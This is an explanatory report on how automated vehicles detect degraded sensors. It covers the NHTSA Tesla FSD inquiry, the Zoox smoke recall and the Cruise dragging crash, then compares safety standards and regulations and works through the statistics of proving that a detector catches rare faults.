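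NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests on 2 July 2026, the day it announced the end of the unexpected-braking investigation. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA divides the detection process into intervals and asks Tesla for the length of each. The table shows why each interval matters.

| Interval | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| From when glare, fog or dust comes into view until the system recognises it | This is the detection latency. |
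| From recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage | The car keeps driving with impaired cameras. |
| From recognition until the driver receives an alert | The system has noticed the problem but the driver may not have. |
| From the alert until the system disengages | This is the driver's time to take over, so it should be long. |

NHTSA also wants to know how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and which kinds of poor visibility it cannot recognise. For every relevant crash, Tesla must state how many visibility alerts the car gave and how long before impact the last one came.

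In one request, the agency asked Tesla for emails, meeting notes and test records related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. It also asked Tesla to explain how the document relates to any design changes. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The letter does not reproduce the document, and its title doesn't show what Tesla's engineers had found.

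NHTSA also asked about two versions of the detector, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it requested the size of the training and test data, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the alarm threshold, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. Tesla must also list changes it made to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause, and any resulting loss of sensitivity.

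Detecting a fault promptly does little good if the driver doesn't notice the alert. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had studied the effect on drivers.

Drivers may also expect too much of the system. The agency listed 15 public statements and asked whether they were accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions".

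Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. A company that does not answer fully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla says on its website that FSD needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. In April 2025, the company told investors that a new capability, "direct photon-counting", eliminates camera degradation from glare. The name suggests that the software uses raw measurements of light instead of a processed picture. This might recover detail that processing would lose, but it can't recover light that fog or dust has scattered before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results and a list of the cars with the capability.

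Musk argues against radar because contradictory sensors confuse the software and create more risk than a single kind of sensor, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina Finance. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but it is still a warning, and a car with only cameras loses that warning when fog blinds them all.

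The same article, dated 5 December 2026, describes the investigation as ongoing. This is weak evidence, since the text is machine-written from public information, but it fits the usual timetable of eighteen months from the upgrade, which would run to September 2027. The article also reports that version 15 of FSD, released in November 2026, changed how the system controls speed in bad weather, though this helps only if the car recognises the bad weather in time.

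### A robotaxi in heavy smoke

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene where emergency crews were working. Nobody had cordoned off the scene with cones. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote operator guided it back out, and the first responders then blocked two of the three lanes with cones. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), except for the location, which comes from The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*.

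Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its vehicles on public roads. It described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at active emergency scenes. The company left the field for the cause blank on the recall form.

Without a stated cause, it is hard to tell whether the vehicle missed the smoke or detected it late. It eventually braked hard, which may have been a late reaction to the smoke or a reaction to something else in the scene, such as a fire engine or a person. In the second case, it may never have recognised the smoke at all. The older software did have some means of recognising heavy smoke, since Zoox describes the new software as enhancing an existing ability to detect and respond to it.

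Zoox first filed the recall on 8 July, before the new software was ready. In the meantime, it strengthened its measures to keep vehicles away from active fires. This reduced the risk without improving detection, but only for fires the company knew about. The updated software reached the fleet on 15 July, 25 days after the event.

The company says that its review found no other event of this kind. That is reassuring only if the vehicles had met heavy smoke before and handled it well, and the filing does not give the number of times they had encountered it. One failure in 50 encounters would be a failure rate of 2%, but if this was the fleet's first encounter, the software failed on its only attempt.

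A week before the recall, the top US vehicle safety official complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

### A frontal collision that the car took for a side impact

The most serious wrong diagnosis involved a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then drove on with her underneath.

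The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise, which published a redacted copy of Exponent's review (Cruise, 2024). The table lists the main events, timed from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 9.7 m/s |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is 6.55 m from the point of impact |
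| −0.25 s | The car sends its first braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 8.3 m/s |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 s | A check on the wheel speeds puts the car into a degraded state |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, about 6 m further on |

The car detected the impact immediately. To work out which side had been hit, the collision software used the tracking software's last positions for nearby objects. But the pedestrian was lying close to the car, and only one raised leg, bent towards the adjacent lane, was in view of the lidar sensors. The tracking software therefore placed her beside the car, and the collision software classified the impact as coming from the side.

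That classification determined how the car responded. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but move out of traffic into the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map marked the lane's edge wrongly, so it drove on to find a better place to stop.

The software had also stopped recognising the pedestrian as a person shortly before the impact. Exponent concluded that this did not affect the car's response afterwards, because the collision software treats every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. A better pedestrian classifier would therefore not have corrected the diagnosis unless it had also located her correctly.

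Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) takes this as a reason to look beyond broken components to insufficiencies in the design.

Koopman also criticises the automatic pullover, which began a twentieth of a second after the car stopped. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again. In Koopman's view, it should at least have needed their permission to move, because it had just struck something and lost track of a person nearby. The pullover was meant to reach a minimal risk condition, but staying still was much safer.

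Sources disagree somewhat about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent considered that a human driver probably could not have, but calculated that the car would have stopped in time if it had braked the moment she landed in its lane. Koopman adds that the car had tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian beforehand and could have recognised the danger earlier. Both agree that, after the collision, an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

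### What finally made the car stop

The car never recognised that a person was underneath it. It stopped because one of its wheels was turning at a different speed from the others.

The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian* quotes the explanation from Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated Cruise's handling of the crash. The left rear wheel was spinning on top of the pedestrian's leg. A diagnostic check classified the unusual speed as a wheel-speed sensor failure and ended the pullover after about 20 feet (6 metres). The car was programmed to travel up to 100 feet (30 metres) in search of a place to stop.

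The car's second diagnosis, a faulty wheel sensor, was also wrong, but it limited the harm. The sensor was working, and its reading was unusual because the wheel was spinning. A more accurate sensor monitor could have made things worse, because the pullover might have continued if the monitor had reported a healthy sensor and the car had not checked why the wheel was slipping.

The response was still slow. The car dragged the pedestrian for about four seconds before the check triggered, then took another three seconds to stop. Exponent describes the response as an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that the car slows down gradually in this mode.

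Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driving software. The company changed the collision software, and with the new version the car would have stayed still after the October crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that, with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

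Cruise had driven just over five million miles when the crash happened. If such crashes occur once every 10 million miles on average, the chance of at least one in five million miles was about 39%. At a rate of one every 100 million miles, it was about 5%. One crash isn't enough to determine the rate, but it fits the higher estimated rate better.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a rare, related problem in which a stationary or barely moving vehicle could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. As a safeguard, Zoox had a separate system that detects impacts and alerts its remote staff.

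### What crash records leave out

Public records rarely show whether a vehicle used a neural network to detect faults. The Tesla letter comes closest, because its references to training data and classification thresholds imply software that learned from examples, though not necessarily a deep network. The documents in the other cases give even less detail.

| Case | Kind of error | What is public about the detector |
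|---|---|---|
| Tesla, poor visibility | no detection or late detection | Tesla trained it on examples; its design is not public |
| Zoox, smoke | no detection or late detection | Zoox calls it software and gives no further details |
| Cruise, impact | wrong diagnosis | it compares several data streams with a changing threshold; Cruise redacted much of the rest |
| Cruise, wheel speed | wrong diagnosis that helped | it compares the rotation of one wheel with that of the others |

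These crashes are therefore poor evidence for or against using deep learning to detect faults. The wheel-speed check that stopped the Cruise car looks like a simple comparison of the kind engineers used long before neural networks.

The records also depend on what companies disclose. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports on two crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further cases in which redactions limit what the public can learn. A system may be engaged during a crash without having caused it, and without the details nobody outside the company and the regulator can check whether it did.

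Regulators can also receive incomplete information. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, but connection problems disrupted several of the screenings, and staff did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks after the crash.

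A detector's miss rate is the number of events it missed divided by the number it should have detected. Even complete crash reports would not be enough to calculate it, because they leave out the events the detector caught and the misses that did no harm because the road was clear or the driver was watching.

If FSD encountered a million episodes of blinding glare and its detector missed 1% of them, there would be 10,000 misses. There would also be 10,000 if it encountered only 20,000 episodes and the detector missed half. If about one miss in 1,100 led to a crash, there would be about nine crashes in either case, and no one could tell from the crash reports which detector was better.

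The data NHTSA has requested would help only in part. The agency could use monthly mileage to calculate crashes per mile, but not misses per episode of glare. Tesla's counts of correct alarms and misses would give a miss rate for its own test examples, which may be easier or harder than the conditions drivers meet. To measure the miss rate on the road, someone would have to take a random sample of all drives, establish independently when visibility was poor, and check whether the detector had flagged it.

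## What evidence do safety standards and regulators require?

Crash reports can't show how often a detector misses glare or fog, so a manufacturer has to present evidence for its detector before the car goes on sale. Four documents guide that work, though none is a law in itself. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for hardware failures, and ISO 21448 deals with sensors that work as designed but can't cope with the conditions. ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning, and UL 4600 covers the safety case that brings the evidence together.

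### Risk classes and hardware targets

Engineers who apply ISO 26262 first list the hazards that a malfunction could cause. They rate each hazard for severity, up to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries); for exposure, meaning how common the driving situation is, up to E4; and for controllability, meaning how easily people can still avoid the harm, up to C3 (difficult or impossible). The ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. As a shortcut, engineers can add the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while lower sums require only ordinary quality management (QM).

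A perception system's failure to detect the road on a motorway is rated S3 for severity and E4 for exposure. Nobody can take over in a driverless car, so controllability is C3 and the hazard is ASIL D. With driver assistance, engineers might argue that most drivers would notice and steer, which would make controllability C2 and the hazard ASIL C. That argument is weaker if drivers stop watching the road.

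A higher level requires a stricter development process and, for hardware, stricter numbers:

| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Dangerous hardware failures per billion hours | under 100 | under 100 | under 10 |

The single-point fault metric compares the failures that can cause the hazard directly, with nothing to stop them, with all failures of the safety-related hardware:

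metric = 1 − (undetected dangerous failure rate / total failure rate)

The latent fault metric concerns faults that do no harm alone but disable a backup or a monitor without anyone noticing.

Both metrics depend on diagnostic coverage, the share of a component's dangerous failures that its monitoring catches. ISO 26262 sorts monitoring techniques into low (60%), medium (90%) and high (99%) coverage. Checking that a reading stays within its valid range counts as low, while comparing it with a second sensor can count as high. A failure counts as covered only if the car also reaches a safe state within the fault tolerant time interval.

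### How 99% coverage uses up the whole target

A sensor path, meaning the sensor with its wiring and electronics, might have 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours. If fault detection covers 99% of them, 10 go undetected. If the path has no harmless failures, its single-point fault metric is 1 − 10/1,000 = 99%, which just meets the ASIL D target.

The absolute target is harder to meet. It allows fewer than 10 failures per billion hours across everything that could cause the hazard, including the computer and the brakes, and the sensor path alone has used all of that allowance. Another 1,000 harmless failures per billion hours in the path would raise the metric to 99.5% without reducing the 10 dangerous failures that go undetected.

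| Coverage | Undetected failures per billion hours |
|---|---|
| 60% | 400 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1 |

A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year drive 300 million hours in total. At a rate of 10 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours, that fleet would have three such failures a year.

Engineers build up the coverage figure from a list of the ways each part can fail. The figures below are illustrative:

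| Failure of the camera path | Rate per billion hours | Coverage | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 600 | 99.9% | 0.6 |
| Frozen image | 300 | 99.5% | 1.5 |
| Image slowly losing focus | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 98.8% | 12.1 |

Loss of focus accounts for a tenth of the failures but more than four fifths of the undetected ones. Timers and frame comparisons already detect missing and frozen images, so a neural network would be most useful for detecting blurred images, where its coverage is hardest to establish.

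The monitor can also fail. If it does so 100 times per billion hours and nobody checks it during a car's 10,000-hour life, the chance that it is broken averages 0.05%. With 1,000 sensor failures per billion hours, this adds 0.5 undetected failures per billion hours. Testing the monitor at every start makes this contribution negligible.

### Why a neural detector fits the numbers badly

ISO 26262 applies these numerical targets to random hardware failures. Laser diodes wear out at different times, so a manufacturer can estimate their failure rate by testing thousands. Software errors are systematic, meaning the same circumstances produce the same error every time until someone changes the design. The standard sets no target failure rate for software and relies instead on written requirements, reviews and tests.

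A trained network is software in this sense because, with fixed weights, it always gives the same output for the same image. If it misses a certain pattern of frost on the lens, it will miss that pattern in every car in the fleet. The number of misses per hour then depends on how often the frost occurs, and a cold week can bring thousands of misses. The chip that runs the network can also fail at random, and the hardware targets work as intended for those failures.

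The coverage figure also changes with the mix of failures. Suppose a detector catches 99.5% of blocked lenses and 80% of slowly fogging ones. If 5% of the real cases are fogging, its coverage is 98.5%. If 30% are, its coverage is 93.7%, and undetected failures in the sensor path rise from about 15 to about 64 per billion hours. Coverage by conventional diagnostics also depends on the mix, but engineers know that mix from component data, and a timer detects a missing image equally well in any weather. The network's detection rate for fogging may change with the lens, the light or the severity, as detection rates did when Mallick and colleagues tested radar networks on a fault severity absent from training.

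The process requirements also fit neural networks poorly. Engineers who review a network's code see only multiplications and additions, because its behaviour comes from the weights. Aslam and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 assume complete, well-defined requirements. An engineer can require a network to detect pedestrians but can't write down which pixel values make a pedestrian in every posture and light, or which make a dirty lens.

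### Glare, and the conditions nobody has listed

Under ISO 21448, the analysis starts with road conditions rather than a broken part. A "triggering condition" is a circumstance that can set off hazardous behaviour, such as low sun over a wet road. Engineers look for such conditions, estimate the risk from each, and change the system if the risk is too high. For glare, they could add a radar, fit a glare detector that slows the car, or forbid automated driving towards a low sun. They then test the known conditions again and search for unknown ones, for example with long drives on varied roads. They continue this work after the cars are sold, because drivers will meet conditions that were missed during development.

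The standard sets no universal failure rate, so the manufacturer has to choose and justify one. For example, if severe glare occurs once in 100 hours of driving, and one episode in 1,000 involves an obstacle that the blinded car would hit, a car without a glare detector would have one such collision per 100,000 hours. If the manufacturer accepts one per 10 million hours, the detector may miss at most one episode in 100. In a region where severe glare is five times as common, it may miss at most one in 500.

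The calculation shows how to derive a required detection rate from road conditions. Such a rate suits a neural detector better than a component failure rate does. But the figure for obstacles is a guess unless someone has recorded thousands of episodes, and the calculation leaves out any condition that nobody has listed.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and adds steps for systems that learn from data. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

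The main addition is a separate set of safety requirements for the data. For a detector of dirty lenses, these might specify each kind of dirt, the share of night images, the lens types and the accuracy of the labels. Engineers have to verify that the dataset meets them. Such a check would have revealed the overlapping scenes and poor labels that Beránek and colleagues found in a public set of dirty-lens images.

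ISO/PAS 8800 covers the choice of network, its testing, the argument that the remaining errors are acceptable, and monitoring once the system is in use. It sets no minimum detection rate, so the manufacturer has to derive one from the hazard and defend it.

GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a regulatory document on AI in cars under which safety systems do not learn while in use. Engineers must treat a retrained network as a new version, and verify, validate and assess it again before a controlled software update. Moriano and colleagues reviewed detectors that keep learning on the road, which would not fit this approach.

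### Splitting a requirement between two channels

ISO 26262 lets engineers lower the integrity level required of a neural network by splitting an ASIL D requirement between two independent elements, at levels C and A, B and B, or D and QM (ordinary quality management). Each element must be able to meet the original requirement on its own. If a simple monitor developed to ASIL D can always prevent a collision, the perception network it checks needs only QM.

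The split is valid only if no single cause can make both elements fail. Engineers look for shared causes, such as a common power supply, the same camera image or the same training data. They also check that a fault in one program can't stop the other, for instance by overwriting its memory. The hardware targets don't change, so the two channels together must still have fewer than 10 dangerous failures per billion hours.

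*Harmonizing Generative AI and ISO 26262 for Safe and Intelligent ADAS Systems* (2026) evaluates an arrangement of this type in the CARLA simulator, with a rule-based supervisor overseeing learned radar perception. In the Dependability Cage of Aslam and colleagues, a trained anomaly monitor has to start the rule-based backup, which shifts much of the demand for evidence from the perception network to the monitor.

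Splitting an ASIL D requirement is harder still for a camera-degradation detector. No rule-based check is strong enough to meet ASIL D for every kind of dirt, fog and glare, and such a check would make the network unnecessary anyway. Two imperfect detectors at ASIL B are more realistic, such as a network that examines the image and a program that compares the distances at which the camera and the radar first detect the same vehicles. When the camera is blinded, the network has to recognise the cause, while the program detects only that the camera is seeing less than the radar.

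### A sample safety case for a camera-degradation detector

UL 4600, which the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case but does not prescribe a technology or a pass mark. It lists many topics and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it does not apply. It also requires an independent assessment and in-service measurements to check whether the safety case still holds.

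Consider a city robotaxi with a top speed of 15 metres per second. With a one-second delay and firm braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 15 + 28 = 43 metres to stop. If dirt shortens the cameras' useful view to 20 metres, the car has to slow to about 9 metres per second. The top claim could be that degraded cameras lead to a hazard less than once in 10 million hours, because the car notices the shorter view and slows down or stops. The argument divides this into smaller claims:

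| Supporting claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers know what degrades the cameras | hazard analysis, published fault lists and test drives | conditions that nobody has listed |
| The detector recognises each condition | detection rates on drives kept out of training, with real mud, fog and low sun | few real examples of rare conditions, such as condensation around a cracked lens |
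| The alarm sounds within half a second | timing measurements in the car | slow degradation has no clear starting moment |
| The car then slows or stops safely | closed-course tests and simulation | needless stops in traffic, and simulated faults that differ from real ones |
| The detector and the perception software rarely fail together | tests of both on the same degraded images, and the comparison with radar | conditions that defeat all of them |

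More testing can narrow the second gap, though the number of faults needed to prove a 99% detection rate is itself a problem. More testing can't narrow the first gap, because testing the listed conditions gives no information about conditions missing from the list.

After launch, engineers can attach a "safety performance indicator" to each claim, a measurement that would expose a false assumption. Schubert and colleagues note that a car can't directly measure the probability that it has missed a pedestrian, so they suggest substitutes such as disagreement among several versions of a network, along with the weather, time of day and speed. A substitute can be wrong too, since several versions may agree on the same mistake.

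An audit would provide a stronger indicator. Suppose the safety case assumes that the detector misses 1% of degraded episodes, and people check 500 randomly chosen degraded episodes by other means. If the assumption is right, they should find about five misses, and the chance of finding 12 or more is roughly one in 200. If they do find 12, the company should withdraw the claim until it can explain the result.

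### What the law requires in December 2026

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 lane keeping and has the most specific rule on degraded sensors. It requires the system to check itself constantly for failures and to confirm its performance, for example by detecting an object at its declared range at least once after the car starts. The system must also have a strategy, such as slowing down or handing control back to the driver, for conditions that shorten this range.

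The newer UN rules for automated driving in general come in two versions. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 takes effect in a country only through national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory should start that process after adoption and must give reasons if it can't incorporate the rules. Under UN Regulation No. 185, an authority can approve a type of vehicle, and other participating countries then recognise the approval. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft of No. 185 on 30 July 2026. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't be in force before the end of January 2027.

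Both versions rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in service, and less on tests with a pass mark, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. The manufacturer has to show that the system copes with failures as well as with normal and critical traffic. Test environments, including virtual ones, must also meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). This matters for fault detectors because much of the evidence for them comes from simulated faults. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) would go further by requiring manufacturers to document the limits of each simulation tool and describe the response to failures, including backups and the removal of driving functions.

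SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), a proposal on the draft rules, points out a gap in reporting. A manufacturer must report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to, but the draft rules do not require a report if the vehicle reaches that condition in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way.

The European Union already approves fully automated vehicles. The consolidated regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal, covers three uses: transport within a predefined area, trips between fixed points, and automated valet parking. Its technical requirements include self-diagnosis of faults and a minimal risk manoeuvre when the vehicle can no longer drive safely. Separate rules for driver assistance, also on EUR-Lex, leave responsibility with the driver, who may not disengage from the driving task.

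China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must manage safety throughout a product's life and carry out simulation, field and road tests. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with language models, describes a required safety file and inspections that combine a review of the file with confirmation tests.

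The Chinese standard seems to give more detail than the UN rules on how a vehicle should respond. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a vehicle performing a minimum risk manoeuvre must be able to change lanes and should stop at the roadside, or in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A Level 3 system can't switch on again until someone restarts the car.

A mandatory Chinese standard for driver assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). Validas, a company that sells safety services, interprets the standard as making functional safety compulsory for Level 2 vehicles in its blog post *China makes ISO 26262 mandatory for L2 vehicles*. Six Chinese draft guides on AI in vehicles, including one on testing AI-based driving systems, were open for comment until 10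 December 2026. They would not be binding.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves an automated driving system before sale. Federal safety standards set no detection rate for sensor faults. NHTSA relies on crash reports, defect investigations and recalls. In its investigation of Tesla's degradation detector, for example, the agency requested the alarm thresholds and miss counts only after crashes. A manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days of discovering it. In a notice, NHTSA has asked to renew its crash-reporting requirements for three more years, with fewer demands on companies.

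The rules therefore differ most in who examines the evidence before a car is sold:

| Rules | Who examines the evidence before sale | What they require on detecting failures |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 (Level 3 lane keeping) | approval authority | constant self-checks, and a strategy for reduced sensor range |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | approval authority | a safety case that covers failures |
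| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | approval authority | self-diagnosis and a minimal risk manoeuvre |
| China's GB 44721-2026 (from July 2027) | inspection body | a safety file, confirmation tests and a minimum risk manoeuvre |
| United States | the manufacturer itself | no specific rule; a missed fault can lead to a recall |

### Are the rules too vague for machine learning?

Aslam and colleagues argue that the car industry lacks standard procedures for showing that learned perception is safe. ISO/PAS 8800 partly fills this gap by listing the steps, but it doesn't specify how good the result must be. Two manufacturers could follow it carefully and still accept very different miss rates for the same fault, such as a dirty lens.

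Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, raises a similar objection to the UN rules. The draft required a system to be as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". In comments to NHTSA, the organisation says this comparison is not enough without objective criteria. It also warns that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise if nobody outside the company reviews it, and wants crash reports to include the distance driven with the system engaged. In its survey of 2,130 US adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one.

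Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomes the UN rules because they do not depend on a particular technology or use. François Guichard, the secretary of the UN working party that drafted them, said in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) that a common framework replaces fragmented national approaches and gives manufacturers certainty. Seven parties, including China, the EU and the United States, proposed in November 2026 to prepare at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, with the last drafts due by January 2029.

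There is also a technical argument for flexibility. A legal minimum of 99% detection would mean little without a fixed set of test faults, because the same detector can score 98.5% on one mix of faults and 93.7% on another. If regulators fixed the set, manufacturers could train their networks on the same kinds of fault and pass without getting better at detecting any others.

A rule can be specific without prescribing a percentage or a technology. Regulation No. 157, for example, requires the car to confirm its detection range after starting. A regulator could also cover a third of a camera lens with mud, vary the pattern from test to test, and require the car to slow down within a second. A network that passed could still fail on fog, so the test would set a minimum and the safety case would have to cover other faults.

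Flexible rules also depend on reviewers who can judge the evidence. An approval authority can reject a safety case that rests on injected faults alone, if its staff know enough about neural networks to see the problem. In the United States, crash investigators may be the first people outside the company to review the evidence.

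## Can the detection of rare faults be guaranteed?

Detection can be guaranteed for a few faults. For example, a working timer that raises an alarm whenever the latest lidar scan is more than half a second old will catch every longer gap. No comparable rule covers fog, dirt or a slowly slipping mount. For those, a manufacturer has to test a neural detector on examples and infer how well it will detect new faults. A strong claim requires testing on hundreds or thousands of faults, and every way of reducing that number relies on an assumption that is hard to check when faults are rare.

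### 299 faults without a miss

Suppose a detector catches each fault with probability R, independently of the others. The probability that it catches n faults in a row is then Rⁿ. With R = 0.99, it has a 37% chance of catching 100 faults in a row, so a perfect score on 100 faults is weak evidence that R is above 0.99.

To claim a detection rate above 99% with 95% confidence, the test must be so long that a detector at 99% or below would pass it at most 5% of the time:

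0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1, so the test needs 299 faults. The general formula, for a confidence C, is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

If the detector misses one fault, the claim may still hold, but the test has to include more faults. The table gives the number needed for 95% confidence.

| Detection rate claimed | No misses | One miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
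| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

If a real fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving, observing 299 of them takes about 3 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each drive eight hours a day would need just over a year to observe that many, and about ten years to observe 2,995.

The faults must be independent, so 299 images of the same muddy lens count as little more than one fault. The claim also applies only to the mixture of faults tested. A detector that misses every case of condensation behind a cracked lens can still have a 99% detection rate if such cases make up 1% of faults. To make a separate claim for each of the 94 fault routines in the toolkit of Possenti and colleagues, a manufacturer would need 94 × 299 = 28,106 faults.

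The 95% means that an inadequate detector would fail the test at least 95% of the time, not that a detector that passes has a 95% chance of being adequate. If a company tests 20 inadequate detectors, one of them may well pass.

### From faults to miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to road deaths. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death before anyone could claim with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

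That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to assess the injury rate.

Testing a fault detector is in one respect easier than measuring a fatal crash rate, because engineers can create faults but can't ethically create fatal crashes. To get a crash rate from the detection rate, however, the manufacturer also has to justify its estimates of how often faults occur and how often a missed one leads to a crash.

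Butler and Finelli (1993), two researchers at NASA, had made a similar argument about software in general in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which amounts to one failure every 10 billion hours on average. One copy would take more than a million years to run for that long, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years.

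They also examined whether engineers could fix errors one by one and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Faster testing helps a program that receives one input a day, but not a flight controller that already processes ten inputs a second.

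Computers can now replay recorded drives on thousands of processors at once, which removes much of the waiting. But replays add no new faults, so a recording of one frosted lens remains a single example however many times it is replayed.

Cars have a looser target than aircraft, but it is still demanding. The strictest ISO 26262 hardware limit is 10 dangerous failures per billion hours. Showing with 95% confidence that cars meet this limit, using only driving data, would take about 300 million hours without such a failure. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would reach that total in one year, but the evidence would come only after the cars had been sold.

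### What prior knowledge can add

The formulas so far use no prior knowledge about the detector, but engineers usually have some from laboratory tests or a similar earlier product. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a prior probability for each possible failure rate and combines it with the test results.

Assessors can seldom justify a complete prior, but conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the detector misses at most 0.1% of faults". It then uses the least favourable prior that fits the statement. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied a variant of this method to driverless cars.

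Suppose the manufacturer wants to show that the miss rate is at most 1%. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% probability that the miss rate is exactly 0.1%, the worst value that fits the statement. The remaining 10% sits just above 1%, because a barely unacceptable detector is the one most likely to pass the test by luck. After n faults without a miss, the odds that the detector is acceptable are

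(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ.

A probability of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, which takes 83 faults instead of 299. The saving depends heavily on the starting confidence:

| Confidence before the test that the miss rate is at most 0.1% | Faults needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

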